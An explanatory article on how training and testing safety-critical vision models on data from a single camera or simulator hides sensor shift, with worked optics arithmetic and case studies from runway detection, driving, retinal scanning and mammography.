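# Training and testing a safety-critical model on data from one sensor

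## What does it mean to train and test a model on one sensor?

To train a machine-learning model to interpret images, engineers collect images, label each one with the answer they want, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. They then measure the model's accuracy on images not used in training. In safety-critical work, where an error can injure or kill someone, this test score is a large part of the argument for putting the model into use. Often, though, all the training and test images come from one type of camera or one simulator. The score then measures accuracy only on images from that source, and adding more of them cannot show whether the model would be as accurate with another camera.

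### From the runway to the model's input

Runway detection is one example. A camera on an approaching aircraft photographs the ground ahead, and the model locates the runway in the picture so that other software can work out where the aircraft is. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, which the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera, which was mounted on a small Cessna for the flight tests. Light passes through a fixed-aperture lens and reaches the sensor chip for at most 5 milliseconds per image. This limit made the images from one test flight darker than the view had looked to human eyes. In a typical digital camera, built-in electronics then turn the raw readings into a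 colour picture, correcting colours, suppressing noise and sharpening edges. The picture may then be compressed. In Daedalean's system, one neural network (a model built from layers of simple adjustable units) finds the runway in the image, and a second network receives only a crop around it.

All of this belongs to the *acquisition chain*, which is everything between the scene and the model's input, including the optics, sensor, in-camera processing, compression, resizing and storage format. The *operational camera* is the camera that feeds the model in real use, together with its acquisition chain.

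The last steps in the chain are software, and they can discard most of the picture. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that brings an aircraft back to the runway's centre line after touchdown. (DAL A is aviation's strictest design assurance level, for functions whose failure can be catastrophic.) Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrinks the rest to a greyscale image of 128 × 256 pixels, divides that into 128 boxes of 16 × 16 pixels, and keeps one number per box, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. It then shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5. The network uses the resulting 8 × 16 grid to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading.

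That final shift cancels a uniform brightness offset between two cameras, but not a difference in exposure, which stretches or squeezes the contrast. It also does not cancel a difference in how the cameras treat highlights, which are this network's only input.

If the camera changes while the runway, the weather and the aircraft's position stay the same, the numbers at the end of the chain still change. This change is called *sensor shift*. One part of it, *format mismatch*, is a difference in how the data are represented, in their resolution, shape, bit depth, colour, frame rate or compression. The mismatch can be large. In *LARD*, the public runway dataset of Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), the training images are nearly square, at 2448 × 2648 pixels, while most of the real landing footage is widescreen, at 3840 × 2160 or 1920 × 1080. To bring both to one input size, an engineer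 has to squash the runway, cut off part of the scene or add blank borders. A model that relies on such traits of its training images can make errors when they change.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their data into three parts. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a guideline by engineers from French rail, aerospace and car-supply companies, defines each part by its use. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters. During training, they use the validation set to check that the model works on data outside the training set and to choose settings such as the learning rate. They use the test set to evaluate the finished model.

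A *source* is one origin of data, such as one sensor model on one kind of platform, or one simulator. If a model's training and test data all come from one source, it is a *single-source model*, and its test, which uses new data from that source, is a *matched test*. A *held-out-device test* uses data from a device that supplied none of the training data.

The easiest way to get a matched test is to shuffle the whole collection and set some of it aside. The well-known flaw is that neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Cappi and colleagues warn against this. The usual remedy is to split by a larger unit. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, each city belongs to only one split (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). The second version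 of the runway dataset uses about half the airports for training and the rest for testing (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026, *LARD 2.0*).

Splitting by airport removes the near-copies, but the training and test images still come through the same imaging chain. Because that chain never varies within the dataset, its effect cannot show up as a difference in score. Paul and colleagues could test the effect of lighting because their images covered four lighting conditions. When they tried a network trained on afternoon images on night images, its squared error rose from about 3.3 to 68.9. They could not run the same comparison for the camera, because every image came from one simulated camera on the right wing of one simulated aircraft.

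Bougacha and colleagues did have the means. They rendered the same list of aircraft positions in five image generators, three based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators. A detector that they trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of airports absent from its training data and poorly on images from every other generator. With X-Plane alone, the airport split would have given them the good result and no hint of the bad one. (The generators differ in their 3D models and ground textures as well as in rendering, so this is a change of source and not pure sensor shift. The reasoning about the split is the same.)

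A larger test set does not help either. Cappi and colleagues give a formula that links the error rate on a test set, $\hat p_n$, to the true error rate $p$, for a test set of $n$ samples:

$$p \le \hat p_n + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat p_n}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If a model gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, the true error rate is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. But the formula assumes that the samples are independent draws from the target distribution, which for operational performance means the images the system will get in use. If those images will come from a different camera, the 1.3% bound does not apply to them. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, list this safety concern as domain mismatch. They say that nobody can accurately estimate performance in the field from test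 data that do not match the target domain.

### The operational design domain

Safety engineers specify the conditions in which a system is designed to work, called its *operational design domain*, or ODD. The term comes from the automotive standards body SAE, whose definition includes environment, geography, time of day and road features. The European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for aircraft. The runway ODD in LARD 2.0, for example, covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the landing threshold, within 3 degrees of the centre line and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. It allows up to 30 degrees of roll at the far end and 10 close in, and it requires good weather and a runway with the standard stripes at its threshold.

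An image can satisfy all of those limits and still come from a camera that the aircraft will never carry, because none of them specifies the camera. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of the world within the ODD, described in words such as weather, road features and traffic participants, from that of the sensor data, which consists of pixels or laser points. The data distribution can differ between two sensors even when the world distribution is the same. Some engineers, however, include sensor properties in the ODD. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, mention types of sensor noise among the conditions to specify, and use the camera's focal length when they translate the landing geometry into properties of the image.

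The same work generated its images with Google Earth Studio, an animation tool built on satellite imagery. The tool could not produce bad weather or realistic nights, so the work restricted its ODD to clear daylight. Support for a second generator, Microsoft Flight Simulator, later made the restriction unnecessary.

### Four things that "one source" can mean

| "One source" means | The same in every image | Still free to differ in use |
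|---|---|---|
| One physical unit | That unit's lens alignment, calibration, defects and wear | Every other unit from the same production line |
| One sensor model, many units | Lens design, chip, processing software | Other sensor models, later revisions of this one |
| One platform or mounting | Height, angle, parts of the vehicle in view, any window in front of the lens | The same camera elsewhere on the vehicle, or on another vehicle |
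| One simulator | Rendering method, textures, idealised optics | Any real camera, and other simulators |

Images from forty units of one camera are better evidence than the same number of images from one unit because they can reflect differences between units, but they are no evidence about a competitor's camera.

It is easy to overlook how a camera's mounting affects its data. In the real footage that Ducoffe and colleagues gathered, the runway tends to appear towards the lower right of the frame, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits. Footage from an identical camera on the aircraft's nose would not show the same pattern.

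A simulator has no physical sensor, and its image processing may be hidden. For example, Google does not disclose how Earth Studio merges satellite images and adapts them to the requested time of day, and Ducoffe and colleagues caution that these steps may introduce biases. The four meanings can also overlap. The images used for Paul and colleagues' system come from one simulator, one aircraft model and one camera mounting. They also show only one runway, which would limit the variety of scenes however many cameras were used.

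### Why so much data comes from one source

Developers train and test a model on one sensor mostly because a second source of data costs money and even the first is hard to get. Ducoffe and colleagues found it very difficult to obtain images taken in flight, and harder still to obtain the matching records of position and attitude. Companies that had such data kept them private. So the team asked for permission to use landing videos from the web and marked the four corners of each runway by hand, stopping at 103 images. With Google Earth Studio, they had to mark a runway's corners only once, as geographic coordinates, and their software could then label any number of pictures of it. The training set has 14,433 images, all synthetic. In their 2024 paper on this dataset, Cappi and colleagues call the cost of labelling enough real images prohibitive, and leave to future work how well the synthetic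 images represent what a real camera would record.

Even adding a second simulator takes work. The same coordinates can correspond to slightly different places in different tools, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes the label wrong, so Bougacha and colleagues had to build a separate table of corner positions for each of their five generators. Rendering took another 15 to 40 hours per generator.

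Another reason is that a project may need a trained model before its new camera has flown and taken any pictures.

### Three deployment situations

How much a single source matters depends on where the model goes next. Call the camera behind the training data A. (An aircraft with no second camera to fall back on when the first one fails has a different problem, one of redundancy at run time.)

**If a model is trained and deployed on sensor A**, a matched test is the right test, provided its scenes cover the ODD. The risk is that the sensor changes as it ages, when a workshop replaces the unit, or when a supplier changes the firmware. Paul and colleagues give sensor updates, calibration and changes of processor or unit as examples of how input data can drift away from what the network was trained on. The guideline of Cappi and colleagues makes the user responsible for checking, throughout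 operation, that the sensors are identical to those used for data collection. That is a strict requirement for a product with a service life of decades, and "identical" could mean the same part number or something much tighter.

When a model is trained and tested on sensor A but deployed on sensor B, the test doesn't measure any of the effect of changing sensors. A model that scores well on A may do slightly worse on B or fail completely. Under the 2020 guideline, developers should identify the differences between the two chains, estimate their effect, and validate the system on data from the actual chain. Only the validation gives a measured error rate for B, and it requires labelled images from B. Models trained in a simulator for use on a real aircraft are always in this position.

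**Train on A, deploy on a mixed fleet.** Operators buy vehicles over many years, so the cameras on them differ. Some of the fleet may carry A, and a test on A is correct for those vehicles, but an average over the whole fleet can hide a high miss rate on the rest. Suppose 90% of aircraft carry A and the model misses 1% of runways on them, while the other 10% carry B and it misses 11%. The fleet-wide miss rate is 2%, which might meet the safety requirement, yet crews flying with B are eleven times as likely to have a runway missed. The fleet-wide rate also changes when the operator buys or retires aircraft, even if the model stays the same.

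Even a single aircraft can have the same problem as a mixed fleet. The design of Paul and colleagues has three cameras for redundancy, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing, each feeding its own network. The training images show the view from the right wing. If all three cameras fed copies of the network trained on those images, the nose and left-wing copies would receive views that were in neither the training set nor the test set.

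## How does a sensor mark its data, and why does a model come to depend on it?

A camera's lens, mounting, chip and software each change the model's input in a particular way, and for some of them simple arithmetic gives the size of the resulting error. How much these changes harm the model's performance depends on which image features it learned to use. Training on one camera does little to make it learn features that are also reliable on other cameras.

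### Focal length and field of view

A lens with a longer focal length magnifies the scene more. Engineers usually give the focal length in pixels, dividing its value in millimetres by the width of one pixel on the chip, so a 6 mm lens over 6-micrometre pixels has $f = 1000$. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ then spans

$$s = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels in the image. A child nearby and an adult further off can span the same number of pixels, so a model that estimates distance from a single image has to rely on regularities in its training data. Suppose that a model recognises pedestrians, has absorbed their usual height, and has met only images with focal length $f_1$. In effect it computes $\hat Z = f_1H/s$. On a camera with focal length $f_2$, the pedestrian spans $f_2H/Z$ pixels and the estimate becomes

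$$\hat Z = \frac{f_1H}{f_2H/Z} = Z\,\frac{f_1}{f_2}.$$

With $f_1 = 1000$ and $f_2 = 1500$, a pedestrian who is 1.7 m tall and 30 m away spans 85 pixels. On the training camera, a pedestrian who spanned 85 pixels was 20 m away, so the model estimates 20 m and the car brakes earlier than it needs to. With $f_2 = 700$, the pedestrian spans about 40 pixels and the model estimates about 43 m. This error is the dangerous one, because a braking system that uses the estimate acts too late.

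The field of view changes with the focal length $f$. If the image is $W$ pixels wide, the camera covers an angle of $2\arctan(W/2f)$. For a width of 1920 pixels, that is about 88 degrees at $f = 1000$, 65 degrees at 1500 and 108 degrees at 700. The camera with the long lens misses people at the roadside whom the training camera would show.

Software can also change $f$, the focal length in pixels. Shrinking a frame to half its width and height halves $f$, because every object then spans half as many pixels. Cropping narrows the view but leaves $f$ unchanged. An engineer can use either method to fit 3840 × 2160 footage to a model that takes 1920 × 1080, and the resulting distance estimates will differ by a factor of two.

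### Mounting height and tilt

Driving models use apparent size less than this example suggests. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023), in *GenDepth*, a paper on estimating depth from one image, cite earlier work which found that such models rely mostly on how low an object sits in the picture. On a flat road, lower means nearer. If a camera at height $h$ tilts upwards by an angle $\alpha$, a pixel $v$ rows below the image centre shows the road at the distance

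$$d = \frac{fh}{v\cos\alpha - f\sin\alpha}.$$

For a level camera, the distance to a point on the road is $d = fh/v$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $h$ is the camera's height and $v$ is the number of rows between the point and the image centre. With $f = 1000$ and the camera 1.5 m above the ground, the road 30 m ahead appears 50 rows below the centre. Changing the focal length from $f_1$ to $f_2$ again multiplies the model's estimate by $f_1/f_2$. The size and position cues are therefore wrong by the same factor, so a model could not detect the error by comparing them.

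If a developer moves the camera from a van to a car, lowering it to 1.2 m, the same patch of road appears 40 rows below the centre, which in training meant 37.5 m. *CHARM3R* (2025), a paper on locating objects in three dimensions with one camera, derives the same tendency for a simple linear model. Raising the camera by $\Delta H$ moves an object's image down by $f\Delta H/Z$ pixels, so the model underestimates the distance, and lowering the camera makes it overestimate. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis with the same analysis, adds that depth computed explicitly from the ground plane errs the other way. To predict whether objects will seem too near or too far, an engineer therefore has to know both how the camera moved and how the model estimates distance.

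A small tilt can change the distance estimate a lot. If the level camera in the example tips down by one degree, the road at 30 m moves up to about 33 rows below the centre and the estimate becomes 46 m. One degree of upward tilt gives 22 m. Koledić and colleagues note that shocks, impacts and extreme temperatures can change the camera's parameters during operation, so these errors can arise even when the vehicle stays the same.

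They also checked which of these effects a trained network shows. In the driving simulator CARLA, they trained a depth network on images from one fixed camera and then changed one parameter at a time, for example the height from 1.5 to 1.2 m, the pitch from 0 to −10 degrees, and the vertical focal length from 570 to 750 pixels. Each of these changes clearly worsened the estimates for the road and the objects on it, but stretching the image horizontally, by raising the horizontal focal length from 1824 to 2400 pixels, did not. The errors mostly matched what the position cue predicts, so the network must also have used other, unidentified cues. The arithmetic above is therefore only a guide to the direction and rough size of the error.

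The network still drew the scene's structure and the edges of objects correctly, so someone checking its depth maps by eye could miss that the distances were wrong.

### Pixel size, noise and colour

A chip of a given size holds fewer pixels if they are larger, so each object in the image spans fewer pixels. Pixel size also affects noise. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects $N$ photons on average fluctuates by about $\sqrt N$. Doubling the pixel's width quadruples $N$ and halves the noise relative to the signal. The electronics add noise that varies with temperature and amplification. Two cameras can therefore produce images of a dim street with the same average brightness but quite different grain.

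A camera records colour through tiny filters in front of its pixels. Most cameras use red, green and blue filters. Some car cameras leave three of every four pixels clear, to gather more light, and put a red filter on the fourth. The same paint therefore produces different pixel values in different cameras, and some colours that are distinct in one camera's images look the same in another's.

Two real cameras usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, simulated the cameras instead. They rendered several thousand city scenes, computed what sensors of different designs would record, trained a car detector on one version and tested it on another. They scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cars and false alarms. Scores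 from repeated training runs agreed to within about 0.01.

Detectors trained with one pixel size also did well on smaller pixels, but poorly on larger ones, where objects have less detail than in the training images. The colour filters hardly mattered. The score stayed between 0.786 and 0.795 across all nine training and test pairings of monochrome, red-green-blue and mostly clear sensors. This result is for cars, which come in every colour, and Liu and colleagues suggest that traffic lights could be different.

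### Processing and compression

In the same simulations, processing steps that remove almost nothing a person would miss reduced detection performance more. One is the choice of bit depth, which sets how many brightness levels a pixel can record, 256 in an 8-bit image and 1,024 in a 10-bit image. When a bright sky sets the exposure, a car in the shade occupies only the lowest few levels, and the 10-bit image records finer differences in its brightness. Detectors for monochrome images scored 0.79 at either bit depth when they were trained and tested at the same one. A detector trained on 8-bit images scored 0.62 on 10-bit images, and one trained on 10-bit images scored 0.72 on 8-bit images.

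Another example is gamma correction, which raises each pixel's value to a power to brighten dark areas. A pixel at 10% of full scale becomes 50% with an exponent of 0.3 and 79% with an exponent of 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that scores were roughly equal across a range of exponents when training and test data used the same one, but training at 0.1 and testing at 0.3 gave poor results. A developer who ran only matched tests would wrongly conclude that the exponent does not matter, and the model could perform poorly if a supplier changed it.

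Exposure control had a different effect. When the simulated camera set its exposure by the brightest part of the whole scene, the detectors scored about 0.7 whichever exposure method they had been trained on. These images were worse, and training on them did not help much. A low score on a new camera can therefore mean either that the images are unfamiliar or that they contain less information, and more training data fixes only the first problem.

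The last steps in many chains are resizing and compression. JPEG, the common photograph format, divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block coarsely. This can leave a regular pattern even when the losses are invisible. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested for traces of such processing in 47 visual encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. The researchers processed images in known ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the encoder's output alone. For encoders trained on pictures and their captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could distinguish six JPEG settings with over 80% accuracy, and could do the same for three degrees of sharpening and three of resizing. Encoders trained without labels or captions generally retained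 the least information about the processing.

Caption-trained encoders also record traces of the camera itself. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with their camera records from Flickr and blanked out the central 95% of each picture, so that the subject would not reveal the camera. They kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with a few of them. This is weak identification, but it used only a thin border of pixels, and the encoders were never trained to record the manufacturer. Many developers now build on such an encoder without retraining it, so their models inherit whatever it records about cameras.

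### Lidar beams

A lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it measures distance directly, without relying on a focal length. It marks its data through the spacing of the points. In a common design, a stack of beams at fixed vertical angles rotates and traces rings over the scene. With 64 beams spread evenly over about 25 degrees, neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart, which is 21 cm at a distance of 30 m, so a 1.7 m pedestrian there returns about eight rows of points. With 32 beams over the same angle, the pedestrian returns four rows, as many as the 64-beam unit would record at 60 m. A detector trained on 64-beam data has learned how densely points cover a person at each distance, and a person with four rows at 30 m never occurred in that data.

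The pattern depends on more than the number of beams. Some units concentrate their beams near the horizon, and others sweep a path that does not repeat from one turn to the next. Manufacturers also use different scales for the strength of the returning light.

### A constant costs nothing in training

The sensor's effects on the data matter because training on images from one camera does not teach a model to ignore or correct for them. Training only lowers the error on the training images, and when the camera never changes, correcting for it does not lower that error. Koledić and colleagues write that a depth-estimation model trained with a fixed camera has "no incentive" to estimate the camera's tilt, height and focal length separately. The model instead learns a direct mapping from image row to distance, with the camera's values built in as constants.

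This dependence is partly useful. The mapping from vertical position to distance is correct for the training camera, and it works even on stretches of road with no familiar object in view. Some researchers have altered training images to try to make models rely more on apparent size. Koledić and colleagues object that ignoring vertical position is neither possible nor desirable, because a model that judged distance by size alone would fail wherever it did not recognise anything. They prefer to supply the camera's parameters as an input. A model that fully exploits its camera can score better on that camera than one that doesn't, so selecting models by a matched test favours dependence.

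### When the device predicts the label

A trace of the sensor does more harm when it helps to predict the answer. Ramos and colleagues showed this by classifying each test image according to its most similar training images and changing only the processing. Predictions improved when the training images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image, and got worse when the images of all the other classes had it instead. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model uses such an accidental clue in place of the feature it was meant to learn.

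In medical data, patients and healthy volunteers often come from different clinics with different machines, so a model can learn to tell the groups apart by machine. In photoacoustic imaging, laser pulses warm the tissue very slightly, and the tissue gives off ultrasound, which the device's detectors turn into a map of blood and oxygen. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compares four devices of the same commercial model. They differed in thermal noise, in laser energy at each wavelength, and in the membrane that touches the skin. One had four dead detectors out of 256, and in another every eighth detector responded slightly early.

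The patient data came from two of the four devices and covered 295 people at a hospital in Erlangen, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Bender and colleagues first cleaned the images in five steps, which included replacing dead detectors, reducing noise and aligning the depth of the skin. They then trained a network to identify which device took each image. Although cleaning had made the images look much more alike to people, the network reached an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With all the wavelengths, the network still reached 0.98 on patches of 3 × 3 mm, about 1% of the image.

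Next they trained networks to diagnose the disease. Each training set had 96 people, half of them ill and half scanned on each device. What the team varied was the correlation between device and illness. At a correlation of 0, each device had 24 healthy and 24 ill people. At −0.5, device 1 had 36 healthy people and 12 ill ones, and device 2 had the reverse. At −1, everyone on device 1 was healthy and everyone on device 2 was ill. The test used 64 other people, and the team calculated the score for different mixtures of the groups. In the paper's annex, *Supplementary*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues give these AUROC values:

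| Correlation in training | Tested with the same correlation | Tested with no correlation | Tested with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| −0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| −0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The matched scores in the second column rise as the data get worse. A team with a correlation of −0.75 and an ordinary held-out test would report 0.92 and believe it had a better diagnostic tool than the team with balanced data. Bender and colleagues also report that, after training at −0.5, the network cleared healthy people 50 percentage points more often on device 1 than on device 2, and detected illness 31 points less often. These gaps are uncertain because each group had 16 test subjects. The 95% interval for the first gap runs from 19 to 75 points, and the interval for the second reaches zero.

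Two features of the study limit how far its results generalise. The patient data came from different versions of the same device model, and the newer one had better laser shielding, so ordinary variation between identical units might leave a fainter mark. The network could also recognise the device perfectly but the disease only moderately well (0.77), which makes it unusually likely to learn the shortcut. Where the disease is obvious and the device is hard to identify, a correlation of 0.5 may have little effect. A second type of network showed the same pattern, so the choice of architecture is unlikely to explain it.

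When all the data comes from one device, the choice of device can't correlate with the label. Adding data from a second device can introduce that correlation if nobody balances the groups across devices. But a single device also changes over time, and Bender and colleagues point out that these changes can correlate with the label. If a clinic scans its healthy volunteers in spring and its patients in autumn, and a sensor element fails in summer, the effects of the failure appear only in the patients' scans and therefore predict the disease.

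### Equally good models that differ on a new camera

Sometimes the training data contain no misleading correlation at all, and the model still fails on a new device because the data left open which model training would produce. Return to the pedestrian, and suppose that the model can infer the focal length $f$ from the image, for instance from the way the lens bends straight lines. Here are three rules that it might learn:

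$$\hat Z = \frac{f_1H}{s}, \qquad \hat Z = \frac{fH}{s}, \qquad \hat Z = \frac{f^2H}{f_1s}$$

On the training camera $f = f_1$, so all three rules give the same distances, and no amount of data from that camera can distinguish them. On the camera with $f = 1500$, they give the pedestrian's distance as 20, 30 and 45 m, and only the middle rule's 30 m is correct.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known as *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Statisticians had already studied such sets of equivalent models, but D'Amour and colleagues argued that they are ubiquitous in practical machine learning and matter once a model leaves the laboratory. They also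 proposed detecting the problem by training the same network several times, changing only the random seed, and checking whether the copies diverge under new conditions. Divergence is evidence of underspecification because the copies should all fail in the same way if a shortcut in the data were the whole cause.

One of its experiments used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on eye images from the United States and India. They repeated this second stage ten times, changing only its random starting values. The training images came from four types of camera, and the team kept a fifth type for testing. The ten models had nearly the same AUROC on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but their scores spread out more on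 287 images from the fifth camera type. A small test set adds some spread by chance, so the team used a test that accounts for sample size. It showed that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

The models also differed in calibration, meaning how well their predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Two of them had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A clinic that referred patients who scored 30% or higher could therefore refer different numbers of people depending on a random number used in training.

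This result comes from fewer than 300 images from one held-out camera type, so it would be thin evidence alone, and it concerns the spread among models rather than the average loss on a new camera. The same paper reports a much larger spread when the images are degraded. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A larger model, pretrained on some 300 million images, was far more accurate on degraded images on average, but after an artificial change of contrast its copies still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, against 0.1 on the originals. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on degraded ones, so picking the best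 of the 50 by a matched test would not have picked the most robust.

For a developer with one camera, this means a good result on a second device applies only to the trained model that produced it. If the team retrains the network with the same code and images, its score on images from the first camera will probably stay the same, but its behaviour on the second device may change.

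## How much does performance fall when the sensor changes?

Reported losses in performance range from under two percentage points to almost complete failure. Most teams train a model on one dataset and test it on another, and the two datasets usually differ in place, population and labelling rules as well as in sensor. To isolate the sensor's effect, researchers would have to record the same scenes with two sensors and change nothing else, but few teams have such data. Readers can therefore judge how much of a loss is due to the sensor only from each study's design.

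### Car detectors on three public datasets

Liu and colleagues, who simulated cameras that differed in one parameter at a time, also ran the usual kind of comparison on real street images. They used three public collections. KITTI and Cityscapes each come from one type of camera, as far as is known, while Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD) mixes many cameras with different lenses and processing. The team trained a car detector on 3,000 images from one collection and tested it on held-out images from all three. The average precision scores were:

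| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | Trained on BDD | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| BDD | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Cityscapes | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The KITTI detector's score falls by 0.64 on BDD, but the change of camera doesn't explain all of the drop. KITTI labels a car only if its box is more than 25 pixels high, so the network learned from images in which distant cars had no label. It then lost points on BDD for missing distant cars that BDD does label. The KITTI images also contain fewer labelled cars than the BDD images, 11,671 against 31,384. Labelling doesn't explain the whole drop either, because the detectors also failed on nearby cars in simulated images with known distances.

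Another part of the drop arises because BDD is harder for any detector. Write $S_{AB}$ for the score of a model trained on sensor A and tested on sensor B. The drop that a developer sees after a swap has two parts:

$$S_{AA}-S_{AB}=(S_{AA}-S_{BB})+(S_{BB}-S_{AB})$$

The first bracket measures how much harder B's data are than A's, even for a model trained on B. The second measures the performance lost by training on A instead of B. From KITTI to BDD, performance drops by 0.64, of which 0.20 falls in the first bracket and 0.44 in the second. The 0.44 includes the effects of differences in labelling and geography as well as cameras.

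The BDD detector does almost as well on Cityscapes (0.66) as a detector trained on Cityscapes (0.70). Liu and colleagues suggest that BDD's variety of cameras may be the reason. This is plausible, but BDD also has the most labelled cars, and its scenes may be more varied.

### Eye scanners at one hospital

Data from a single hospital can remove some of these differences, because the patients follow the same referral route and the same doctors label their scans. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) reported an early example of a large fall in performance after a change of scanner, in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional pictures of the retina made with near-infrared light. For each scan,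 the system recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

The system uses two networks. The first assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, such as a tissue layer, a sign of disease or an imaging artefact. It was trained on 877 scans, and specialists had outlined the tissues in about 3 of the 128 slices in each scan. The second network uses only the resulting tissue map to recommend a referral. It was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans. This split is meant to confine the scanner's influence to the first network. A swollen retina should produce the same map on any scanner, so the second network should not need to change.

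The system gave the wrong referral for 55 of 997 patients, or 5.5%, when tested on the same type of Topcon scanner that supplied its training data. The two best of eight human experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong when they worked from the scan alone. A single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also got 5.5% wrong, so the two-stage design was no more accurate on this scanner type.

The team then ran the unchanged system on scans of 116 other patients, taken with a second type of scanner, made by Heidelberg Engineering. The error rate was 46.6%. The first network had classified unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional retinal layers. The maps from the team's five copies of this network differed strongly on the new scans. Such disagreement is a warning sign that can be detected without labels. The scans themselves were readable. Five retina specialists, who also had the patients'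 notes and a photograph of the eye, made between 2 and 4 errors each on the same 116 cases.

To fix the system, specialists outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 Heidelberg scans. The team retrained the first network on scans from both scanner types, did not change the second network, and used no new referral labels. The system then got 4 of the 116 cases wrong, or 3.4%. On a third scanner type, made by Zeiss, the original system got 16.4% of 61 scans wrong, and adding 6 outlined scans to the training data reduced this to 9.8%.

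These samples are small. With 4 errors in 116 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so the result doesn't show that the repaired system works better on the Heidelberg scanner than on the Topcon. On the Zeiss scanner, errors fell only from 10 to 6. The initial drop in performance is far too large to be chance, but it isn't typical, because the team picked the Heidelberg scanner partly for how much its images differ from Topcon's. The Zeiss result suggests that performance falls less when the new scanner is more like the original.

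The patients also differed between scanners, although the team selected them by the same rules. The data came from 28 Topcon and 9 Heidelberg units across 32 sites, so the collapse reflects a difference between scanner types rather than a quirk of two machines.

### Mammography machines from three makers

*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reports an equally large loss in British breast screening. The networks had to identify the women with the densest breast tissue, roughly the top quarter, because dense tissue can hide a tumour and raises the risk of cancer. The labels came from a commercial program that measures density. One network trained on images from 2,169 women screened on Hologic machines, and another on images from the same number screened on General Electric (GE) machines.

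The Hologic network had an AUROC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images, and 0.56 on GE images, which is little better than guessing. The GE network scored 0.97 on GE images, so those images contain the information that the Hologic network failed to use. It scored 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two makers. A third network, trained on an equal mix of images from all three makers, did significantly better than the Hologic network on Siemens images.

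Each make of machine imaged a different group of women, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The women with GE images closely resembled those with Hologic images in age (59.4 and 59.7 years on average) and breast density (7.2% and 7.7%), yet the Hologic network failed on them. The women with Siemens images were older and had denser breasts, and the network did fairly well on them. Differences in hardware fit the pattern better. Hologic and Siemens machines use the same detector material and 70-micrometre pixels, while GE uses a different material and 100-micrometre pixels. But each maker also processes its images differently, and Hickman and colleagues could not separate the effects of hardware and processing.

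They checked whether luck in training could explain the differences by training five more networks on separate groups of Hologic patients. All five scored between 0.974 and 0.982, but they were tested only on Hologic images. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that scored similarly on eye photographs from familiar cameras scored differently on photographs from a new camera, so another Hologic network could score noticeably above or below 0.56 on GE images.

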